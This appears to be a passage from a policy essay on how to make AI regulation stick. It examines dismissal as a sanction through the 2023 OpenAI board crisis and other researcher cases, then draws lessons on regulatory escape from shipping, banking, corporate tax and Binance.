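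The reviewer must also be independent of both sides. The *Just Security* article recommends boards that have binding powers, are paid for by an industry-wide fund, and are not appointed by companies. Meta's Oversight Board meets this standard only in part. Its decisions on particular cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not, and Meta provides all its funding. Courts are more independent, though the Anthropic litigation shows that judges can disagree sharply about the same conduct, especially when a government invokes national security.

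Advance notice can also defeat the sanction, because a guilty party may use the time to leave. American courts recognise this problem, and Lin noted that the government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before a hearing if the group might otherwise move it. An AI regulator could use the same exception to suspend a licence or stop a transfer for a few days, and then hold a prompt hearing. It would have to act before a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, since a later freeze would not recover the copies.

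## Whether dismissal binds AI researchers and executives

An independent review of dismissals matters little if a dismissed researcher loses almost nothing. There seems to be no public count of dismissed AI researchers and where they went next, so the evidence comes from a few cases in AI and from large studies of financial advisers and police officers. The fullest record concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom the board dismissed in November 2023 and reinstated five days later. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued OpenAI, and most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026.

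### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including the subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. The board's members were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

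Sutskever wrote a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board relied on it in part when it voted 4–0 to dismiss him, according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause and cited doubts about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, AP reported. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

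Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted the "misunderstandings". The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the trial did not settle whether Altman deserved to lose his job.

GeekWire reconstructed the five days from more than 200 court documents, many of them exhibits that Musk's side had selected. On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the board told Murati that she would become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, it told Altman that he was dismissed, and it announced that he had not been "consistently candid". Murati had told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes earlier. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company within hours. Head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers also resigned that day.

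By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Sutskever later recalled that OpenAI's directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put them in charge of OpenAI. Those talks soon ended.

Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

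On Monday the staff threatened in a letter to leave "imminently" unless the board reversed its decision. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed, including Sutskever. They also had options besides Microsoft. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce offered to match their salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to his start-up, Inflection.

On Tuesday Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two of his colleagues. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that the board could have ignored him, according to GeekWire. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

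Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the settlement. In March 2024 the law firm that carried it out concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

### Why the board gave way

Toner said Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the non-profit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

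Toner's second point matters because she had not been afraid of losing the company. During the crisis, a lawyer warned her that the dismissal might ruin OpenAI and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign. Fortune (2023) reported that she answered that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission". But after Microsoft's offer, if OpenAI had collapsed, many of the same people would have continued the work under Altman at a company that the non-profit did not control.

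Some invented numbers show how such an offer can change a board's decision. Suppose the directors think that removing the chief executive is worth 30 to the mission. If the staff resign and scatter, the mission loses 40, and if they all move to one competitor, it loses 100. If there is a 50% chance that they resign and scatter, the expected loss is 20, so the board should hold firm. If a competitor then offers everyone a job and there is an 80% chance that they all accept, the expected loss is 80, so the board should give in.

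Microsoft also made the move affordable for the staff. It estimated that absorbing them would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee, enough to match their pay and unvested OpenAI shares. Nadella told the court that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He preferred to keep them at OpenAI, but said in his deposition that the worst outcome was for everyone to join Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft therefore had a selfish reason to be the first to hire someone who had been dismissed, unlike Greif's Maghribi traders, whose self-interest led them to refuse dismissed agents.

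The board's poor communication is another explanation for its defeat. It gave the public one vague sentence, and Nadella said he could not get a clear answer from the directors either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, summarising the journalist Keach Hagey's account, says the board failed to persuade executives and employees. Sutskever said in a deposition that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. His report suggested people the directors might want to question, but he did not discuss with the other directors whether to question them. After the dismissal, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling it an "evil coup".

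Staff were angry before Microsoft made its public offer. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Toner's testimony is consistent with this, because she said the offer made the threats more believable, not that it created them. A fuller explanation from the board might have persuaded some employees to stay. A board may survive either if it communicates well or if its staff have nowhere else to go.

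Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a sale of OpenAI shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Staff who hoped to sell had a reason to want Altman back whether or not he had misled the board. This would help explain why they demanded his return instead of accepting jobs at Microsoft. Sutskever owned shares too, and said at the trial that they were now worth about $7 billion, according to Calcalist. He said he had changed sides instead because he feared "the company would be destroyed".

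Toner later said many employees had also feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, so the 97% figure probably overstates how many would have left. The number is unknown because nobody had to carry out the threat. For the threat to work, the board only had to believe that enough employees would leave.

The case is a poor guide to ordinary dismissals because few people can take most of a company's staff with them. It is better evidence about whether a laboratory's board can discipline a popular chief executive. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice" and called for regulation. A regulator would not depend on staff loyalty in the same way, but it would still need a sanction that applied at the chief executive's next laboratory.

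### Barret Zoph's move back to OpenAI

Zoph had less power over Thinking Machines than Altman had over OpenAI, so his case is closer to an ordinary dismissal. *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Zoph and Murati had announced their departures from OpenAI on the same day in September 2024. At Thinking Machines, Zoph was a co-founder and chief technology officer.

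Murati reportedly attributed Zoph's January 2026 dismissal to "unethical conduct", while OpenAI said it did not share that concern and had been working on hiring him for weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati dismissed him on Wednesday. Zoph and both companies declined to comment on the record or did not respond to Kahn and Goldman.

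Both accounts could be true, because someone who is about to leave can also have broken a rule. If Murati's account is right, the dismissal was a sanction for misconduct. It was not one if she acted because he planned to leave, as Simo's account may imply. In either case, the dismissal did not keep him out of a leading laboratory, because a competitor announced a new job for him within the hour.

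As a founder of Thinking Machines, Zoph may still have lost valuable unvested shares. The company was valued at about $12 billion and was discussing a new investment at a $50 billion valuation. OpenAI may have made up some of the loss, but nobody has published the terms.

Thinking Machines had more visible losses. OpenAI hired Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the team, on the same day as Zoph. Reports of two more departures followed on Thursday. Several investors told The Information that they had not expected the news at all. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and suggested that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt the start-up's fundraising. If so, OpenAI gained from disrupting a competitor as well as from the work its new employees would do. A start-up that expects a competitor to hire its staff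 for this reason may hesitate to dismiss a senior researcher, even for good reason.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Reports said the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, figures ByteDance called greatly exaggerated. The company later sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said he had denied responsibility, and its allegations should not be read as proven.

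That December, a paper with the former intern as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He had worked on the paper, which presented a new method of generating images, at ByteDance with colleagues there and at Peking University. Some researchers objected to the award because of the alleged sabotage.

The award is weaker evidence than Zoph's new job. The paper had been submitted before the dismissal, and the conference judged the research, not the researchers' conduct. But a prize like this can make other employers more interested in someone. A dismissed researcher keeps the credit for earlier work, which may be worth more to a scientist than a good reference.

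### How easily other researchers move

The best-known researchers can often choose among several laboratories. Meta recruited Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines in 2025, and Daniel Gross from Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. Kahn and Goldman report that Meta's offers reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more. They also suggest that researchers leave young companies for better access to chips. Someone dismissed by a start-up may therefore end up with more computing power than before.

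Most staff stay longer than these stories suggest. A 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire found two-year retention rates of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. The figures show that people often move between competing laboratories, but they do not separate dismissals from resignations, and they predate much of Meta's recruitment in summer 2025.

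Immigration law makes dismissal far worse for some people. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa usually has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A famous researcher can probably find a sponsor in a week, but a junior engineer accused of misconduct may not find one in time. Dismissal can therefore be a powerful threat to a laboratory's junior staff and almost no threat to the people who make its most important decisions.

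### What happens to dismissed advisers and police officers

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) followed every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. The data include customer complaints that ended in a settlement, regulatory penalties and some criminal cases. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. The study compared what happened to advisers in the year after misconduct with outcomes for the rest.

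| | After misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm within a year | 48% | 19% |
| Share of those leavers who joined another advisory firm within a year | 44% | 52% |

These figures imply that about 73% of advisers were still in the industry a year after misconduct, 52% at the same firm and 21% at a new one. For other advisers the figure is about 91%. Misconduct therefore ends some advisers' careers, but most stay in the industry.

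The gap between 44% and 52% may understate the stigma, because many advisers who leave without misconduct have chosen to retire or change careers, while those who leave after misconduct may be trying harder to stay in the industry. The study also found that firms hiring advisers with misconduct records tended to pay less and to employ more of them. In the simple model, these advisers face an exit cost, but they move to firms where their colleagues are less likely to object.

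Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, which shows that the first sanction often fails to stop the conduct. This does not prove that rehiring made them worse, since they may have been more likely to break rules all along.

Grunwald and Rappaport (2020) found a similar pattern among police in *The Wandering Officer*, using employment records for about 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over three decades. In an average year, just under 1,100 officers working in the state, about 3% of the total, had previously been fired from a police job. These officers tended to move to smaller agencies with less money.

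The study compared these officers with new recruits and with experienced officers who had never been dismissed. Those with a past dismissal were more likely than either group to be dismissed from their next job and to face a complaint about their moral character. Closer scrutiny from supervisors could explain some of the difference. But the difference still gives an agency good reason to ask why an applicant's last employer dismissed them.

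AI has far fewer important employers than finance or policing, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of a dismissal. A rumour can reach all the leading laboratories in a day. But a dismissed financial adviser usually ends up at a worse firm, whereas Zoph went to one of the strongest companies in the field. A leading laboratory may hire a dismissed researcher because so few people have the same skills, while small police agencies may hire a dismissed officer because they cannot attract anyone better.

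### Non-compete clauses

A laboratory could make people lose more by leaving with a non-compete clause, which stops them from joining a competitor for some time afterwards. In the no-shirking condition, a year away from the field has much the same effect as a year of unemployment.

Michigan had long refused to enforce non-compete clauses, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban on enforcement, apparently by accident, as part of a wider antitrust reform. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track when inventors changed employers. After the repeal, inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to states that still refused enforcement, and by more for inventors with narrow specialisms.

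The study is unusually useful because the change was accidental. Employers had not lobbied for it in response to some other trend that might explain the result. But patents show a move only when an inventor files one before and after it. The effect is also modest, and most inventors who would have moved under the old law still did so. In later work, Marx, Singh and Fleming found that the change encouraged inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-compete clauses. Enforcing these clauses can lead people to choose another jurisdiction, as a strict AI law in one state can.

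Most AI laboratories in the United States cannot rely on non-compete clauses anyway. California has refused to enforce almost all of them since the nineteenth century, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines are all based there. Since January 2024, state law has also declared them void regardless of where or when they were signed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban most non-compete clauses nationally that year, but a Texas court struck down the rule before it took effect, and the FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025. Other states still set their own rules, and in 2025 Florida allowed clauses of up to four years for some highly paid staff.

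Britain enforces reasonable noncompete clauses, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some London staff from joining competitors for up to a year on full pay. Such clauses can lengthen a researcher's absence from the field, but paying someone a full salary not to work does little to punish misconduct. The clauses also apply to people who leave because they object to the laboratory's conduct. If California enforced them, Jan Leike could have faced a year outside safety research when he left OpenAI.

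### Misconduct registers and antitrust law

A shared register would target misconduct more precisely. Laboratories could record findings of serious misconduct, such as sabotage or the theft of model weights, and check the register before hiring. If the entries were accurate, the register would not harm honest researchers who changed jobs.

American finance already has such a register. BrokerCheck, a free website run by the industry's self-regulator FINRA, publishes advisers' employment histories and many kinds of complaint. Firms that hired the advisers in the study by Egan and colleagues could look up much of this information. A new employer can learn about past misconduct from a register, but the register has little effect if the employer does not mind the misconduct.

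Suppose a laboratory values a dismissed researcher's work at 10 and estimates a 10% chance that the researcher will commit another serious breach. If a breach would cost the laboratory 20, the expected loss is 2 and it will hire the researcher. If the law also made the laboratory pay for harm to the public, raising the total to 200, the expected loss would be 20 and it would not hire the researcher. The register is useful in the second case because the laboratory then has a reason to take its contents into account.

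Another solution is to forbid employers from hiring people who were dismissed for misconduct. In England and Wales, police forces may not employ anyone on the College of Policing's barred list, which includes officers dismissed for misconduct. Parliament created the list, and a dismissed officer can appeal. AI research has no equivalent licensing body. Governments could set one up for a few sensitive jobs, such as those with control over the weights of the most capable models, without licensing everyone who writes machine-learning code.

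Laboratories that agreed among themselves to a similar ban would risk breaking antitrust law. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled and promised to stop. Employees then sued, claiming that the agreements had held down their pay, and the companies and Lucasfilm eventually paid $435 million to settle.

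Those agreements covered employees who had done nothing wrong, so a pact limited to proven sabotage would be easier to justify. But competitors would still be jointly deciding whom not to hire, and each would have a financial interest in making its staff less mobile. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange for making its members cut their private telephone links with a Texas securities dealer without giving him an explanation or a chance to reply. An AI industry group that blacklisted researchers without these protections would invite a similar lawsuit, even if its motive was safety.

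It would be less legally risky for an independent reviewer, like the one described earlier, to publish findings of serious misconduct and for each laboratory to decide for itself whether to hire the person. That would avoid an agreement not to hire, but any laboratory could still hire them. OpenAI hired Zoph even though it knew of the allegation against him. A published finding might have made that decision harder to defend, but only a law or a regulator could have prevented it.

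## What other industries show about moving to escape rules

Even when a law binds every employer in a country, a company that dislikes it can look to move abroad. The leading AI companies are too young and too few to show how often this happens. Economists have measured it in older industries for decades and found that it depends mostly on what has to move. A steelworks is hard to relocate, a loan is easy, and a shipowner can register a ship in another country without changing its route.

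### Factories and pollution rules

The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to countries with weaker ones. Early studies found little sign of this. They typically compared industries' spending on pollution control with their countries' imports, and the industries with the highest costs did not seem to lose more business to foreign competitors.

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) argues that such comparisons are biased for three reasons. Industries differ in ways the data do not record, so a polluting industry may stay put because it needs local ore or cheap power. Trade can also affect regulation, for example when a government goes easy on an industry that is already losing to imports. Finally, official statistics lump clean and dirty producers together.

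Averaging across an industry can hide the effect of regulation. In an invented example, the dirtier half of an industry spends 10% of its revenue on pollution control and the cleaner half spends 2%, so the average is 6%. A new rule raises these figures to 14% and 3%, and the dirtier half closes, which leaves an average of 3% among the surviving firms. Anyone reading the statistics would see the cost of regulation fall while imports rose, and would conclude that regulation had not caused the increase.

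Levinson and Taylor designed their estimates to deal with these problems and applied them to American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution control costs had risen most. In the 20 industries hardest hit by regulation, the increase in net imports that their working paper attributes to regulation was more than half of the total growth in trade.

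*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that for most industries, unlike those 20, pollution control was a small part of costs and had no visible connection with trade. The industries with the highest control costs also tended to be the hardest to move. The paper did find a significant effect on imports from developing countries and in industries that were both polluting and mobile. In the simple model, most firms had a small reason to leave and a large X, and the few with a large reason often had the largest X.

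Rising imports do not prove that a factory moved, because an American plant may have shrunk while a Mexican competitor grew. *Pollution Havens* (2022) points out that studies of American net imports do not show where foreign production or pollution increased. The two warnings about AI laws described earlier, that developers will leave and that Chinese rivals will gain, differ in the same way, and the trade figures could support either.

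Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider literature in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and concluded that environmental rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity in the short run and affect where firms put their plants, especially in a small group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects were small compared with general trends in production.

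Europe's carbon market, which requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emit, had even less effect on business. According to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the market cut carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and its effects on companies' economic performance were either insignificant or positive. But governments gave away most of the permits in those years and the price was often low, so firms may have stayed because complying cost them little.

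### Bank lending

Money is much easier to move than a factory. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries, they compared the yearly growth in the banks' outstanding loans and investments with the strictness of both countries' rules, which they took from three worldwide surveys of regulators. Their estimates allow for distance, language, income, legal institutions and any fixed differences between countries.

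Bank money tended to flow from strict countries to lax ones. Banks' foreign claims grew by 2.9% a year on average, and the country with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do could expect growth about 2.25 percentage points higher than the country with the most. A typical difference in the strictness of capital rules, which limit how much a bank can lend on borrowed money, added about one point to outflows from the stricter country and reduced inflows to it by about 0.8 points.

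These effects are moderate, and they depended on more than weak rules. They were much stronger in receiving countries that were rich or protected lenders and property well. A bank avoiding its regulator still wants courts that will make borrowers repay. An AI developer would similarly want legal protection for its models, as well as electricity and chips.

Houston and colleagues also looked at where 301 large banks had set up abroad. Banks from strict countries were more likely to own a subsidiary in a country with lighter rules. This is a more direct test, because a subsidiary has to follow its host country's rules, while cross-border loans from headquarters often remain subject to the rules at home.

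Governments may have written their rules in response to the flows. Houston and colleagues tried several methods of ruling this out and got similar results, but they accept that nobody can exclude it completely. Although banks were moving money to escape rules, there was little sign that governments in general were loosening those rules to attract it. Most countries tightened their restrictions on banks' activities over the period.

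Later researchers mostly agree that strict rules at home change what banks do abroad, but disagree about whether this is harmful. A 2013 paper by Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell found that banks facing tighter restrictions and capital requirements at home had lower lending standards abroad. In a literature review, Ichiue notes that both this paper and the one by Houston and colleagues use data that end in 2007 or 2008, before the financial crisis led governments to rewrite many of the rules.

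Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 deals between 1995 and 2012 in which a bank bought control of a foreign one. The buyers tended to come from more strictly regulated countries than the banks they bought. They may have been escaping their regulators, or well-supervised banks may have been strong enough to buy weaker ones and improve them. Karolyi concludes that not every form of regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern.

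### Ships, flags and ports

Every merchant ship needs a country of registration, whose flag it flies and whose law governs it on the high seas. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands charge fees to register ships for owners anywhere in the world. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. An owner who dislikes one country's rules on crews or safety can register elsewhere, mostly by filing paperwork, and the ship can keep the same route, cargo and customers.

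This left coastal countries exposed to ships they did not regulate. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage, while Liberia, which was responsible for the ship's standards, had little to lose. European governments could not stop owners from registering ships in Liberia, but they could inspect the ships that entered their own harbours. In 1982 fourteen of them agreed to do so jointly under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding.

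A ship that trades with Europe has to enter a European port to load or unload. Inspectors there can check its fire doors, engines and crew contracts whatever flag it flies. They detain a ship with serious faults until the owner repairs them. If a ship is detained repeatedly or ignores an order, the countries in the inspection agreement can ban it from all their ports. The owner can't avoid this by changing the ship's flag, because each hull has a permanent identification number.

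Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 60% of them, detained the ship in 688 and imposed 19 bans. Ships flying the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands accounted for 35% of the inspections.

| Flag | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 548 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% |
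| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% |
| All flags | 16,474 | 688 | 4.2% |

The three largest open registries are much closer to Norway than to Cameroon. All three are on the Paris MoU's White List, which compares a flag's detentions over three years with an allowable rate of 7%. A flag with N inspections qualifies if it has fewer detentions than

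0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

The last term allows for chance, so that a flag does not qualify just because inspectors happened to miss its worst ships. Panama had 5,731 inspections, which gives a limit of about 369 detentions, and it had 338.

Owners care about the list because a White List flag is one of the conditions for a low risk rating. Inspectors check low-risk ships only every two or three years, but high-risk ships about every six months. A registry that lets standards slip therefore exposes its customers to more delays in port. Registries still compete for owners, but they now have a reason to compete on quality as well as on price and leniency.

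These figures do not show how much port inspection improved safety. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the rates do not describe all shipping, and there is no comparison group of similar ports without inspections. The detention rate also rose from 4.03% in 2024 to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU could not trace the rise to any one area of safety.

The system's main gap is ships that never enter a member's port. Paris MoU warns that substandard ships are passing through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022, so a tanker can load at a Russian port and sail past Denmark to a buyer in Asia without meeting a Paris MoU inspector. It may still face an inspection on arrival. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* counts a record 35,546 inspections that year and reports a falling detention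 rate.

Some shipowners no longer obtain a real registration. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes a growing number of "false flag" ships, which fly a country's flag without that country's knowledge and carry no genuine certificate. A port can catch these ships only if they arrive there. The Paris MoU's committee discussed the problem in May 2026 and decided to write guidance for inspectors, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

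### Corporate profits and the minimum tax

Companies can move taxable profits even more easily than they can change a ship's flag, and they have done so on a huge scale. A multinational can do this without moving its staff, factories or customers. Its subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell goods cheaply to a sister company in a tax haven, or borrow from that company at a high interest rate. The multinational can also transfer a patent, trademark or algorithm to the haven and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it.

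Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that companies shifted $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023. That was 34% of the profits companies booked outside their home countries, up from 4% in 1975. The shifting cost governments about 8% of their corporate tax revenue.

Companies do not report how much profit they shift, so the estimate is based on comparing foreign-owned firms with local ones. In most countries, foreign-owned firms make slightly less profit per euro of wages than local firms do. In Ireland in 2015, they made about eight euros, while local firms made about half a euro. The method treats the difference as shifted profit. At the local firms' rate, a foreign firm that paid €10 million in wages would make €5 million in profit. If it reported €80 million, the other €75 million counts as shifted.

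The method assumes that, without profit shifting, foreign firms in a haven would be about as profitable as local ones. That is a strong assumption for companies like Apple, but earlier work by the same research group supports it. According to Gidron and colleagues, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman's *The Missing Profits of Nations* found that differences in equipment, industry and research spending could not explain the gap in profitability. The figures before 2015 are less certain because they assume that shifting by all companies grew at the same rate as shifting by American ones.

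Governments have had some success in reducing profit shifting. The share peaked at about 36% in the late 2010s. American companies account for all of the fall since 2018, when a new law cut the main US corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and imposed a minimum tax on some of their foreign income. They shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023. Over the same period, the share for companies based elsewhere rose from 27% to 31%. The contrast fits the idea that a home government can tax its own companies' profits wherever they book them. But the law changed several things at once, and Gidron and colleagues call their analysis provisional.

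In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed to Pillar Two, a 15% minimum tax on multinationals with revenue above €750 million. Suppose a multinational makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes profits at 25%, and could book that profit in a haven that charges 5%. Shifting it used to save 20. Under the minimum tax, some government will collect another 10, so shifting it saves only 10. Shifting profits out of a country that charges 15% would save nothing.

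The haven can collect the extra 10 itself. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. This deals with the problem of the last country to join. In the earlier example of an AI agreement, the tenth country gained by staying out because companies moved there. A haven that stays out of the minimum tax gains much less, because companies pay the 15% anyway and the extra 10 goes to another government.

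President Trump withdrew the United States from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the tax to American companies. The tax survived, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* recounts. In January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a compromise, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* calls a "side by side" arrangement. Corporate groups with an American parent can now opt out of top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits booked elsewhere. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* explains that they must still pay any top-up tax a country charges on profits booked there.

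For American groups, the exemption partly restores the advantage of a haven that stays out of the global minimum tax, since no other foreign government can collect the tax that the haven doesn't. Only America's own tax on foreign income limits that advantage. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer the compromise to abandoning the minimum tax.

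Early results suggest that few companies have left. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large increases in revenue. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving the island because of the higher tax. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

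It is too early to call this a success. The Guernsey figure comes from an official with a reason to sound confident, and a tax expert told the *Financial Times* that companies would want to wait and see how the rules worked. High revenue in havens also means companies are still booking profits there. The tax has made one kind of move less profitable, but governments can still compete because the January compromise protects some tax incentives for companies with real operations in a country. The competition may now shift to subsidies.

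### Binance

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance went further than choosing a lenient country and claimed to have no headquarters. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, told an audience in 2020, in effect, that the company's office was wherever he was sitting. He had founded it in China in 2017, shortly before the government shut down such exchanges. Binance moved to Japan, where the regulator warned it for operating without a licence, and then announced a move to Malta. In 2020 Malta's regulator said that it had never licensed Binance.

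American law applied because Binance had American customers. In 2019 the company said it would block them and opened a separate exchange for the United States. Prosecutors found that it had kept many of its most valuable American traders on the main exchange and helped them hide where they were. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions. It agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion and accept independent monitors. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive and later served four months in prison.

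Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, yet he flew to Seattle to enter his plea. His reasons are not public, but a company that handles other people's money needs banks and business partners, and few of them would deal with a fugitive's exchange. Having no headquarters had helped Binance avoid licensing for years, but it could not secure those relationships.

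Binance had six years to become the world's largest crypto exchange before it agreed to a $4.3 billion penalty in a settlement, and it kept that position afterwards. The US derivatives regulator made it give up $1.35 billion in fees from American customers. If those fees were the whole gain, the penalty would have deterred Binance only if it thought the chance of punishment was above 31%. The true gain was probably larger, since big American traders also made the exchange more attractive to everyone else.

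The US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a separate lawsuit against Binance in May 2025, and President Trump pardoned Zhao that October. Neither decision was related to Binance moving. Binance had claimed to be based nowhere, but in December 2025 it chose a regulator by obtaining licences in Abu Dhabi for its global exchange.

### Paper moves first

Across these industries, companies moved legal and financial arrangements far more readily than plants and staff. Pollution rules had small effects on most manufacturers over many years, while a third of foreign profits ended up in tax havens where the companies often had few employees. The contrast is large, although the sizes are not directly comparable because one study measures imports, another the growth of lending and another a share of profits. Whether a company moves seems to depend more on what it would have to give up than on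 how strict the rule is.

The cases also suggest that rules are harder to escape when they are tied to where a company does business than to where it is registered or based. Shipowners could avoid rules tied to a ship's registration by changing its flag, and Binance could avoid rules tied to a headquarters by not having one. These moves did not work against authorities that controlled the ports the ships used or could punish Binance for serving their residents. The Brussels effect works the same way on a larger scale. The same distinction separates Californian rules on models sold in the state from rules on models trained there, as discussed earlier.

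Rules enforced through customers or ports still need someone to find the breach. Binance hid its American traders for years, and a tanker can avoid inspection by staying away from member ports. The minimum tax instead works because several governments have the right to collect the same money, and each gains by collecting it if the others do not. Safety rules lack this incentive, since a government that inspects a developer in place of a lax neighbour pays for the inspection and earns nothing from it.

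### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer is partly like a manufacturer and partly like a patent holder. Its data centres are expensive to move, but it could quickly transfer legal ownership of a model to a foreign subsidiary, and it can send the model's weights across a border over the internet. The tax evidence suggests that developers would transfer ownership if a rule depended on who owned the model, but the pollution evidence suggests that they would be slower to move the chips. Developers that rent their computers may be able to move more easily than steelmakers can.

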